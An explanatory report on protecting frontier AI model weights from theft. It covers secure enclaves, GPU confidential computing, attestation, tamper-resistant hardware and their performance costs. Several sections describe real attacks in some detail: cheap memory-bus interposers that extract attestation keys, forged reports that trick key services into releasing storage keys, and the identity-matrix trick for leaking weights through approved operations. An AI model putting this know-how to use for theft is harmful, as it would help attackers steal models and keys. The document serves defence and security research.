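A badge opens a door but does not decrypt anything, so a thief who reaches the machines still has to attack the hardware. Entry vestibules and two-person rules make it harder to get that far with one badge.

A login key can be more useful to a thief than a badge, because it can open an account with access to the weights. The risk depends on whose key it is. Most employees' accounts should not be able to copy a frontier model, but the few people with emergency ("break glass") access can reach every storage key. The thief usually needs a password or PIN as well.

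NIST allows 18 hours for revocation, which is long enough to copy a 1.56 TB file, the size of the Kimi K3 model discussed earlier, at about 190 million bits a second. That rate is a small fraction of what a data centre's connections can carry. A limit on outgoing data would help even before anyone noticed the theft.

*SoK* questions whether extracting the key from a payment card gains a thief anything over simply using the stolen card. Extracting a key can help a thief who is after model weights, because the thief can then return the original device, leaving the owner with nothing to report and nobody to start the revocation. A cloned login key may therefore work until the company happens to replace it, whereas a stolen badge works for hours.

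The vulnerability entry for EUCLEAK also lists the YubiHSM 2, a small device that holds keys for servers, with firmware older than 2.4.0. If a company uses one to sign the software that its machines accept, someone who extracted the signing key could make malicious software look genuine to machines that load the weights. The leak affects ECDSA private keys, though, so it would not directly reveal a storage key that decrypts the weights.

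## Secure enclaves for model weights

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, keeps unencrypted weights out of reach of every account, including those of the people who run the machine, so a thief can't use a cloned login key to copy them. This matters most when a company runs its model on hardware that someone else controls, such as a rented cloud server or a machine on a customer's premises.

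### From an encrypted file to a running model

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a reference design for this, not a deployed product. In outline, the model goes through six steps.

1. The owner encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. A key service, a separate system that stores keys and releases them only under set rules, holds the storage key.
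2. A server starts an enclave, and the hardware records a fingerprint of the software loaded into it.
3. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprint and the public key.
4. The key service checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, it encrypts the storage key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
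5. The enclave decrypts the storage key, uses it to decrypt the weights, and loads the model.
6. The user's computer encrypts each prompt so that only the enclave can read it, and the answer returns encrypted too.

The host, meaning the server's ordinary software under its operator's control, carries the report, the encrypted key and the encrypted file. It can't decrypt the key or the file because the private key never leaves the enclave. Replaying an old report doesn't help the host either, because the key service would encrypt the storage key for an enclave that no longer exists.

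Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting the weights and protecting the user's data as separate aims, and a service can pursue either one. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone, is built to protect the user's data. Apple owns both the models and the servers, so it has no outside operator to hide the weights from. A user's device sends requests only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection. Google's Private AI Compute offers a similar service on Google's own accelerators.

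### Keeping the operator out of memory

Today's enclaves are often whole virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical server. Software called a hypervisor manages them and can normally read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, the main enclave technologies for server processors, remove that access.

Secure enclaves protect model weights in memory through isolation and encryption. The processor's hardware blocks the hypervisor, the host's operating system and attached devices from reading the enclave's memory. Each protected virtual machine also has its own temporary key, and an AES circuit inside the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026). Isolation stops malicious software, while encryption protects against someone who reads the memory chips or the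 wires leading to them. The weights are still unencrypted inside the processor.

### What a signed report proves

The fingerprint in the report comes from a process called measured boot. Before the machine starts each piece of software, it computes a hash, a short number that changes unpredictably if anything in the software changes. It then combines the hash with the contents of a special register:

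new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next piece of software)

H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings together. Software can add to this register but can't set it to a chosen value. A malicious program that starts early in the process can't erase its own trace, because the machine measured it before running it. (Secure boot is a different check, which stops the machine from running software without an approved signature.)

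The hardware signs the final values with a private key. A chain of certificates, each signed by the one above it, links that key to the manufacturer, so the key service can check that the report came from a genuine chip.

The attestation report shows which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. An approved program could contain a bug that leaks the weights, or a hidden feature designed to leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that the model's owner and the cloud company both be able to read the source code, and that each build the program independently and compare the results. This requires a build process that always produces the same file from the same code. The program should also contain no secrets, because anyone can take it apart and read them.

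Old versions are a particular danger. If the owner fixes a flaw but forgets to remove the old version's fingerprint from the key service's list, an attacker can start that version, obtain the storage key with a valid report, and then exploit the flaw.

### Where to keep the storage key

Cloud companies' own key management services are the easiest to use. But an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can change the rules for releasing keys and decrypt the weights outside an enclave. The cloud company could technically do the same.

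An owner that runs the key service on its own machine avoids this problem but has to write the code that checks reports, and a mistake in that code could let a fake enclave through. The remaining option is to put the key service inside an enclave, so that the storage key never exists outside one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. It is awkward because some enclaves have no permanent storage and would lose the key if they stopped running.

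One proposal for the riskiest models is to keep the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. A thief with an administrator's emergency access would then have to act while the service is online, or bring it online and risk someone noticing.

### Extending the enclave to an accelerator

A CPU enclave alone is not enough to protect a large model's weights, because accelerators do most of the arithmetic. Nvidia added confidential computing to its accelerators with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the Blackwell generation. Much of the design is secret, but Gu and colleagues reconstructed how it works on the H100 by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip.

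The H100 can't read the enclave's encrypted memory directly. When the system starts, Nvidia's driver, which runs in the virtual machine and controls the accelerator, sets up temporary keys with the chip. To send the weights, software in the virtual machine encrypts them and places them in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The accelerator fetches the encrypted data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Both sides count the messages, so the check fails if the host resends an old one.

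The weights are unencrypted in the protected region. The chip protects them with a firewall that stops the host from reading the region, and with packaging that puts the memory next to the processor. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers, which a host normally uses to manage the chip. About 8% of the addresses returned a value in ordinary mode, but only 1,042 of about 4.2 million did in confidential mode. Nvidia has not published what those 1,042 are for.

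*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that weights stay encrypted in Blackwell GPU memory. However, the paper's list of encrypted paths covers only connections between chips, and the study did not test any security property. It is safer to assume that weights in GPU memory are unencrypted.

Large models also need links between accelerators. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), an eight-accelerator Hopper server encrypts traffic to and from the processor but not the NVLink traffic between accelerators. Blackwell encrypts both, for up to eight accelerators assigned to one virtual machine.

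### Why the accelerator needs the processor's enclave

Nvidia's design needs two enclaves, one on the processor and one on the accelerator. A virtual machine in the processor's enclave receives the weights first, decrypts them and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. It also holds the temporary keys and configures the accelerator. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine can take the weights without attacking the accelerator. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies that found security flaws in TDX or SEV, and warn that such flaws need prompt updates.

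The virtual machine also checks that the accelerator is genuine. Each H100 has a unique secret fixed in the silicon during manufacture. The chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware (its built-in software) to produce the key that signs its report. A program in the virtual machine traces the certificates up to Nvidia's, checks with an Nvidia service that none has been revoked, and compares the measurements in the report with approved values. The user enables the accelerator for confidential work only after these checks pass. The result can't be trusted if an attacker controls the virtual machine.

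A remote owner therefore has to check both the processor and the accelerator. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes an online service that examines the two chips' reports together, after which the owner can release the key to the weights.

Some information still leaks between the two enclaves. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the H100 but leaves most of the surrounding details readable, such as the status of each call. The time a transfer takes also roughly indicates its size. Some signals that a task has finished are unprotected, so the host might be able to forge them. None of this exposes the weights, but it could help an attacker work out what the model is doing, much as radiation does. The researchers reported the problems to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the remaining details.

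### What it costs to run

Encryption slows communication more than arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB a second for encrypted transfers from the processor to each Blackwell B200 accelerator. At that rate, filling the B200's 183 GB of usable memory with weights would take about 18 seconds, a minor delay for a model that then runs for days.

The larger slowdown comes from the many small jobs that the processor sends to the accelerator as the model runs. Submitting one job took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a test that imitated a language model producing one token for each of eight users, the processor submitted about 181 jobs, and the step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. An extra 12 microseconds per job accounts for about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added to the step, so 12 microseconds is best treated as a minimum. When the software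 recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as a single job, the slowdown was 4%.

Results on real models vary with the software and hardware. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a rented H100. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the slower, confidential result, but the table shows the loss relative to normal operation.

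| Test | Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Unmodified serving software | 35% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | about 3% |
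| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training | 10% to 13% |
| NVIDIA | Blackwell Ultra (B300) | Qwen3.5-397B, tuned software | 1.0% to 7.5% |

Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance. Its 14 published results average about 96%, which is still very good. Nvidia sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so both have a commercial interest in reporting small slowdowns. But the explanation is plausible, and Asad and Grunseid also report a large slowdown for unmodified software, which makes their low figures more credible. Wang and colleagues did not investigate what caused the slowdown they measured, so we can't tell from these results how much better Blackwell is than the H100.

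Training overhead is harder to reduce because the accelerators constantly exchange data over encrypted links. Even so, a 13% overhead is much smaller than that of masking, which can double running time.

### Enclaves the size of a rack

Many of the largest models run on racks of 72 Blackwell accelerators, which use Nvidia's Grace processor. Nvidia lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace, so these racks lack the processor enclave that the design above depends on. The Vera processor, which replaces Grace in the newer Vera Rubin racks, supports it, and Nvidia calls the new system the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the system encrypts data travelling between its processors and accelerators. An owner could then keep a model split over 72 chips inside one protected boundary, compared with a limit of eight chips on Blackwell.

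Another improvement removes the staging buffer: with newer standards for encrypting the connection itself, a compatible processor and a Blackwell accelerator can exchange data directly, without software encrypting it first. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect this to be faster. Any switch between the two chips must also support the standards.

### What the vendors exclude

Nvidia's threat model covers malicious software and "basic physical attacks". One stated goal is to prevent interposers on memory and processor connections from leaking data, though researchers have since used interposers to attack encrypted memory. The threat model excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and any attempt to shut the machine down. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe its memory, which they expect to carry a high risk of destroying the chip.

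The "Side-Channel Attacks" section of Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper covers the server's remote-management controller and debugging ports, but not measuring power draw or radiation with a probe. An enclave doesn't hide those signals, because the multipliers inside it still process unencrypted weights.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose definitions Nvidia follows, aims to make attacks uneconomic rather than impossible. That standard is reasonable for most business data, but an attacker after a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train could afford to ruin many chips. The standard is weakest for a server on a customer's premises, because the operator owns the chips.

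### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator that stays secure even if an attacker controls the processor next to it. The table compares some of their main requirements with Blackwell.

| Requirement in the draft SL5 Standard | Blackwell today |
|---|---|
| A permanent identity key in the hardware, and signed reports | Available |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Available for up to eight |
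| The accelerator alone controls who can read its memory | Depends on the processor's enclave |
| The accelerator checks the signature on every program it runs | Depends on the processor's enclave |
| Protection against harmful combinations of approved operations | Missing |
| Tamper protection wherever weights are unencrypted | Outside Nvidia's threat model for sophisticated attacks |

An accelerator can leak weights while running only approved operations if a hostile host combines them. For example, the host could supply an identity matrix (1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere) as the input to a matrix multiplication, an obvious operation to approve. The output would be the weight matrix, which a second approved operation could copy to the host. Signing the individual programs would not stop this, because both are legitimate.

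One proposed remedy is to have the accelerator's firmware check the order of operations as well. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators that does this and excludes the processor from the trusted components. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, so the host only passes along data it can't read. Under the SL5 draft, an accelerator would have to cut off the host's access before decrypting anything and encrypt the results before restoring that access.

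Leaving the processor out would make the flaws in TDX and SEV much less important for the weights, but the accelerator would have to take over the virtual machine's current work, including obtaining the storage key and enforcing the rules on what may run. The other remedy is to combine a model's operations into a few large programs and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or together. This needs no help from the chip's maker but makes the software harder to write.

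Most of these features cannot be added to a finished chip. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but warn that the features take years to develop, so buyers would have to influence designs now. They also ask buyers to test a sample of accelerators on delivery to confirm that memory isolation works, reports are valid, and the chips reject unsigned firmware.

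### Why not compute on encrypted weights?

Homomorphic encryption would avoid all of these problems, because the machine would never decrypt the weights. It relies on ciphers that allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The simplest form of RSA, for example, lets a machine multiply two numbers without decrypting them. It encrypts a number by raising it to a public power and keeping the remainder after division by a public number. With a power of 3 and a divisor of 33, 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 8 × 31 = 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. The product of the original numbers, 8, also encrypts to 17.

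A neural network needs both addition and multiplication, and this form of RSA can't add. Fully homomorphic schemes can do both, but they hide each number by adding a small random error that grows during the calculation. The machine has to refresh the encrypted numbers before the error makes the answer wrong, and each refresh takes a lot of computation. Encrypted numbers also take up much more memory than unencrypted ones, and functions such as ReLU are awkward to build from additions and multiplications. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the technique was not ready for the scale and speed such models require.

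Even with faster arithmetic, homomorphic encryption would produce encrypted answers. In an ordinary scheme, the key that decrypts them also decrypts the weights, so a robot that held the key could leak the model. Without the key, the robot would have to ask the model's owner to decrypt every result before it could move.

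## Attacks that read encrypted memory from the bus

An enclave encrypts the data it stores in the server's main memory, so an interposer fitted there picks up only encrypted data (ciphertext). In autumn 2025, researchers showed that ciphertext is enough to extract keys from enclaves, using equipment costing under $1,000.

### Why ciphertext can reveal the data

Intel and AMD encrypt server memory with AES in a mode whose output depends only on the key, the data and the address, so identical data at the same address gives identical ciphertext as long as the key stays the same. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption, and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) names it as a major root cause of the 2025 attacks.

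Suppose a program sets one memory address to zero at start-up and then uses it to hold the bits of a secret, one after another. The ciphertexts in this example are made up and shortened.

| Moment | What the program stores | What the tap picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 0 | 8F |
| First secret bit | 0 | 8F |
| Second secret bit | 1 | 3A |
| Third secret bit | 0 | 8F |
| Fourth secret bit | 1 | 3A |

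The observer has no key and cannot decrypt 8F, but if they know that the program starts by storing 0, they can conclude that 8F stands for 0 and 3A for 1, and read the secret as 0101. If the address can hold more values, the observer needs a longer dictionary of ciphertexts and the values they stand for.

The method works only on data with little variety. Intel (2026), in a technical paper on its memory protections, explains that an observer needs a separate dictionary for each 16-byte block of memory. A block of 16 random bytes has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so an observer would practically never see the same value twice. Eight 16-bit weights fill such a block, and the enclave normally writes them to their address only once, when it loads the model. A passive tap therefore reveals almost nothing about the weights, or about a storage key that simply sits in memory.

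An attacker can read a key when software processes it in small pieces, as in ECDSA signing. The software often prepares a small table of values, then works through k, the secret number that EUCLEAK also recovered, a few bits at a time, fetching one table entry for each piece. With 4-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 fetches. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table and used it to recognise which entry the software fetched. Each match gave them a piece of k, and k gives the private key. Signing code that takes the same time whatever the secret is does not prevent this, because the ciphertext still differs between entries.

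### Old data that still decrypts

Server memory encryption also lacks freshness, a guarantee that the processor reads the latest data it wrote. Suppose a program stores the number of PIN attempts a user has left, and a wrong guess lowers it from 3 to 2. An attacker who puts the old ciphertext back in memory resets the count to 3. The processor decrypts it without error because it was valid ciphertext for that address.

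Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs did not have these weaknesses, because their encryption varied with every write and the processor checked for old data. Chuang and colleagues say Intel gave up these protections to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. According to Intel's paper, the newer enclaves do not protect against replayed data if the attacker has physical access, and they keep data confidential only from someone who sees the ciphertext once, not from someone who watches it change.

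### Four attacks in a year

The table lists the published attacks on DDR4 and DDR5, two successive generations of server memory. All of the attacks require physical access to a server.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of the equipment | Effect on the bus | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Only reads | Extracted an Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM, October 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects addresses | Read and changed memory in Intel's SGX enclaves |
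| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Only reads | Extracted an Intel attestation key and signing keys from an AMD enclave |
| DDRop, September 2026 | DDR5 | Under $200 | Discards writes | Took control of Intel TDX virtual machines and forged their reports |

WireTap used a passive tap to exploit deterministic encryption. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers could build the tap from second-hand electronics. Battering RAM exploited the lack of freshness. After an earlier attack by the Battering RAM group in 2024, Intel and AMD added a start-up check for memory modules that map two addresses to the same place. The Battering RAM device behaves normally during that check and redirects addresses later. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers worked on the attack, concluded that the underlying hardware remained exposed despite the vendors'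 fixes. The WireTap researchers described the two attacks as closely related (The Hacker News, 2025).

The move to DDR5 mattered because the newest enclaves use it. Before TEE.fail, published estimates put the cost of a memory tap at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues took an attestation key from a fully patched Intel machine, which Intel's own checks rated "UpToDate". On AMD, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine. They did not obtain the key that signs AMD's attestation reports, which AMD's design keeps out of main memory. AMD had recently added a feature that hides ciphertext from a malicious hypervisor, but it does not protect against someone reading the bus.

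The attacker in these experiments also controls the server's ordinary software. This requirement doesn't limit the attacks much, because anyone who owns the server has that control, and enclaves are supposed to withstand such an attacker.

DDRop came a year after TEE.fail, which needed bulky equipment and slowed-down memory. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, instead used a small board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The board makes writes to memory disappear without the processor detecting it, so a protected machine keeps using old contents. On Intel's TDX, the researchers switched a protected virtual machine into debug mode, which opens it to inspection. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

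### What one stolen attestation key is worth

A thief with an attestation key can sign a report far from the machine the key came from. If the report contains the approved software fingerprint and the thief's own public key, the model owner's key service will encrypt the storage key so that the thief can decrypt it. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, Chuang and colleagues forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

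The thief can extract the key from a server they bought themselves, without entering the victim's building. Every organisation that accepts any up-to-date Intel chip as trustworthy is then exposed. Intel can revoke the key only after it learns of the theft, and the thief can extract another from a second server.

The machines that run the blockchain Secret share one master key, from which the network derives its other keys. Each new machine receives the master key after attestation. The WireTap researchers joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation report and received the master key. A fleet of servers has the same weakness if every server receives the same storage key for a model.

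A thief would gain much less by tapping the machine that runs the model. The variety of the weights is one problem. Another is that TEE.fail's equipment monitored only one memory channel, while Intel's enclaves require a server with at least 16. Forging a report avoids both problems, because the storage key decrypts the whole file.

The thief still needs the encrypted file and a way to get a request to the key service. A careful owner makes both difficult for a stranger, but a dishonest hosting company already stores the file and starts the servers, so it can route the request through a machine with no protection.

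Stolen processor keys also undermine Nvidia's accelerators, whose attestation depends on the processor's enclave, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* points out. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and presented a genuine accelerator report from a different computer as their own. They passed Nvidia's attestation while running their workload, including a language-model interface, with no enclave protection. A model owner who checked both reports would have sent the weights to an unprotected machine.

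### The vendors' position

Intel and AMD both say these attacks are out of scope. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to a 2021 paper that disclaimed protection against replays by physical attackers, and said it would not issue a formal vulnerability notice. In its *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel extended the list of affected products to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 but kept its position. AMD says in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

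Vendors respond that they documented the limit in advance and that data centres have guards. The objection is that whoever controls the building is often the party that customers bought enclaves to exclude. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes enclaves as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. That separation is incomplete if the customer has to trust whoever runs the chip not to open the case. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) made a similar point before the attacks appeared, noting that attestation identifies a genuine platform but gives no information about its surroundings.

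Each side is right about some customers. In a large cloud company's data centre, an enclave still stops hackers and administrators who work remotely, and they far outnumber the people who can open a server unobserved. The Ritual developer estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, so protection against it there depends on the company preventing even brief physical access by an insider. On a customer's premises, the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks leaves out the attacker the model owner should worry about most.

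### Changing the encryption

The thorough remedy is to use a counter in the encryption and increase it with every write, so that the same data gives different ciphertext each time. A check value stored with each block lets the processor detect old ciphertext put back into memory, because that ciphertext belongs to an earlier count.

A 56-bit counter for every 64 bytes adds 11% to the memory needed, or about 110 GB for 1 TB. That is too much to keep inside the processor, so most counters have to sit in the same exposed memory, protected by further levels of counters, with only the last few kept in the processor. If each block of counters covers eight blocks below it, 512 MB of memory needs eight levels and 1 TB needs twelve. In the worst case, the processor has to fetch a block from every level to check one read. It usually has recently used blocks cached, and researchers have published designs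 with estimated slowdowns of a few percent or less. But adding these counters requires new processors. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a software update cannot change the encryption circuit in existing ones.

Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models already offer a partial defense, an optional mode that stores a 28-bit check value with every 64 bytes of memory. A random alteration has about one chance in 268 million of passing the check. The value takes space normally used to correct memory errors, so the mode adds no memory traffic but makes the server worse at correcting errors. Intel says the mode helps against address tricks like Battering RAM's. It does not stop replays, because the old data comes back with its old, valid check value, and it does not stop a passive tap from building a dictionary.

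Software can protect its most sensitive values by mixing in random numbers before storing them. Intel warns that doing this only once just makes the dictionary larger, so the program needs new random numbers for every write and memory to store them. This is reasonable for the small amount of code that handles keys, but it requires rewriting that code.

### Tying a report to one machine

Nvidia's attestation failed because an accelerator's report proves that a genuine chip exists somewhere, but not that the chip is in the server requesting the weights. A fresh random challenge would not fix this, because the thief can forward it to the computer with the genuine chip and return the answer, as in the badge relays.

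Owners could keep a list of which accelerator belongs to which server, but a thief with a listed processor's signing key could still lie about the pairing. A stronger remedy would be to encrypt the storage key so that only the accelerator can decrypt it, because a borrowed report would then be useless without the chip that produced it. The draft SL5 Standard's proposal for accelerators that do not trust the processor is a step toward this, but it also requires buyers to wait for new hardware.

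### Checking where a machine stands

Until the hardware changes, a model owner can ask for proof that a server is in a building they trust. Each processor has a unique identifier that appears in its report or its certificates. An organisation can sign a statement that an identifier belongs to one of its machines, and the key service can refuse processors without such a statement. A key that an attacker extracts from their own server then fails, because the manufacturer's certificate ties it to an identifier that no trusted organisation has signed for.

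Sakurai compares several versions of this idea, including his own.

| Method | Who confirms the location | Processors | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's cloud keys (VLEK) | AMD, for registered cloud companies | AMD | Apparently closed to other organisations |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner or cloud company | Intel | Tied to Intel's identifiers |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, using a TPM (security chip) | Mainly Intel | 300 to 550 milliseconds per TPM report |
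| Proof of Cloud | A group of independent organisations | Several | People have to inspect machines and vote |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD, Arm | About 5 milliseconds |

According to Flashbots' *Mind The Gap*, the method that uses a TPM combines two roots of trust, the chip's manufacturer and the data centre's operator. The TPM can itself become a weak point. In May 2026 the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind TPMs, published draft guidance on interposers fitted to the wires between a TPM and the processor, *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers*.

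Intel's method is moving towards a standard. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft from July, sets out the format of the signed statement. Intel's tool makes each statement valid for five years by default, but the draft advises shorter periods because a statement can still name an owner who has since sold the machine.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an outsider's assessment from the first half of 2026, found that the large cloud companies differ in what they sign. Microsoft's Azure provides a certificate chain showing that a virtual machine runs in Azure, but customers cannot confirm that the Microsoft software underneath matches its published source code. Amazon signs the reports of its Nitro system, but Nitro does not use the memory encryption that Intel and AMD provide, so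 it offers no defence against an Amazon insider with physical access. For ordinary protected virtual machines, Google signed nothing that tied the hardware to its buildings, so the developer could run Google's published firmware at home and get an identical report. Google was reportedly working on this, and it does sign reports for a more restricted service that runs customers' containers (packaged programs).

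An AI company can easily keep a list of approved processors, because the company or its cloud provider knows which servers run the model. The blockchain networks that suffered most from these attacks wanted to admit strangers' machines, which AI companies rarely do. But relying on a list means trusting the operator again, which enclaves were meant to make unnecessary. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. A list also fails to protect a server on a customer's premises, because the customer physically controls the approved machine.

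Software attacks weaken the lists too, because they can take a key from a listed machine without anyone opening it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes how to use software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's third-generation EPYC processors derive their report-signing keys. An attacker with that secret can also derive the keys for later firmware versions, so an update does not restore trust in the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (2026) reports another software attack, disclosed in April, that forged AMD's reports by leaving a memory access table uninitialised during start-up. AMD treated that flaw as a vulnerability and issued firmware updates, in contrast to its response to TEE.fail.

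### Memory inside the accelerator's package

None of the four bus attacks reached the memory of a data-centre accelerator, which sits inside the chip's package and has no socket for an interposer. A successful tap there would probably yield the weights directly, without needing a dictionary or a key. The evidence that such a tap is hard comes more from how the chips are built than from published attempts.

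An attacker may not need to target the accelerator, because the weights first pass through a protected virtual machine on the processor. DDRop gave its researchers control of such a machine on Intel hardware. They did not use it to steal a model, but someone with the same control could take the weights before they reached the accelerator.

Many devices in the field lack even the packaging. If a robot's computer keeps unencrypted weights in memory chips on its circuit board, an attacker can read them by tapping that memory as the model loads. Deterministic encryption would be an improvement there, because weights vary enough that it would hide them from a passive tap. The device's owner could still attack the keys, with no time limit.

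## Tamper resistance and the protection of keys inside hardware

An attacker who has a device can take their time opening it, so the hardware must react to a break-in if its keys are to stay secret. Designers combine tamper evidence, tamper resistance and tamper response.

Tamper evidence means an attack leaves marks an inspector can find later, such as a torn seal. MIRI suggests casting the electronics of its monitoring devices in clear resin mixed with reflective particles. Inspectors record the pattern of particles, and anyone who cuts into the resin disturbs it. MIRI also suggests placing a plate of tempered glass under each rack, which shatters if someone drills up through the floor. Tamper resistance means making entry slow or destructive, for example with a steel case or hard resin. Tamper response means the device detects the attack and automatically erases its keys.

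Tamper evidence only helps if a trustworthy person inspects the device before anyone relies on it again, so it suits a data centre. A customer who opens a robot to copy its model has no reason to care about a broken seal, and tamper resistance only slows that customer down. Tamper response can destroy the secret before the attacker reaches it.

### Inside a hardware security module

A hardware security module is a small computer that stores keys and uses them on request without releasing them unencrypted. The IBM 4770 is a very well-protected module on a card that plugs into a server, and its published security policy describes its parts (IBM, 2023).

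- **Mesh.** A sensing layer surrounds the electronics. Such layers typically consist of fine conductive tracks whose electrical properties a controller measures continuously. A drill or blade that breaks a track, or connects two of them, sets off the alarm.
- **Sensors.** The card monitors temperature and voltage. It treats anything below about −38°C as an attack, because memory keeps its contents for longer after a power cut when it is cold, and a thief could freeze the card to preserve the keys.
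- **Battery.** The alarm and the key memory keep running when the card is unplugged. Waiting for the battery to run down doesn't help a thief, because the card also erases its keys when the battery voltage drops too low.
- **Key erasure.** The card clears its most sensitive memory in less than a millisecond. It can never start again.

Erasure is this fast because the card only has to clear a small battery-backed memory. That memory holds the key to the card's permanent secrets, which are stored encrypted in flash memory and are unreadable without the key.

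To avoid destroying keys needlessly, the card reacts less drastically to milder conditions. Above about 83°C, for example, it stops working until it cools down but keeps its keys. It destroys them only above about 90°C. Owners can also back up keys by splitting them into shares, much as masking splits a weight. A chosen number of shares rebuilds the key, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

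### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

The US and Canadian governments test modules like this against FIPS 140-3, set out in NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). The four FIPS levels are unrelated to RAND's SL1 to SL5. The table combines the summaries of physical requirements in *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019) by atsec, a testing laboratory, and AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024).

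| Level | What the module needs physically |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, and an opaque covering that hides the inside |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, tamper response at covers and doors, protection against probes pushed through openings, and either sensors for abnormal temperature and voltage or tests showing that such conditions do not compromise security |
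| 4 | Tamper response over the whole enclosure, sensors for abnormal temperature and voltage, and protection against deliberately induced errors |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for a device in an attacker's possession. A level 3 module can rely on a switch that detects when someone lifts the lid, while a level 4 module has to detect entry from any direction.

IBM's 4770 passed at level 4 under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, all FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list in September 2026, though agencies may still buy the modules for existing systems. The move reflects the age of the standard and is not evidence of whether anyone has broken the card.

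A high FIPS 140 level also covers less than a buyer might assume. IBM's certification lists "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable, and FIPS 140-2 put power analysis in that category. A mesh detects drilling but not a coil held outside it. FIPS 140-3 adds separate requirements for such non-invasive attacks, with testing at levels 3 and 4. NIST warns that conformance does not by itself make a module secure, and describes the main goal as making an attack cost more than the attacker could gain.

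### Opening chips and forcing errors

In an invasive attack, the attacker opens a chip's packaging and can place a fine needle on a wire that carries a key. This requires a laboratory and usually ruins several chips. In a semi-invasive attack, the attacker exposes the silicon but does not touch the wires. The attacker can then use a laser pulse to free electrons in a small area and change a bit there.

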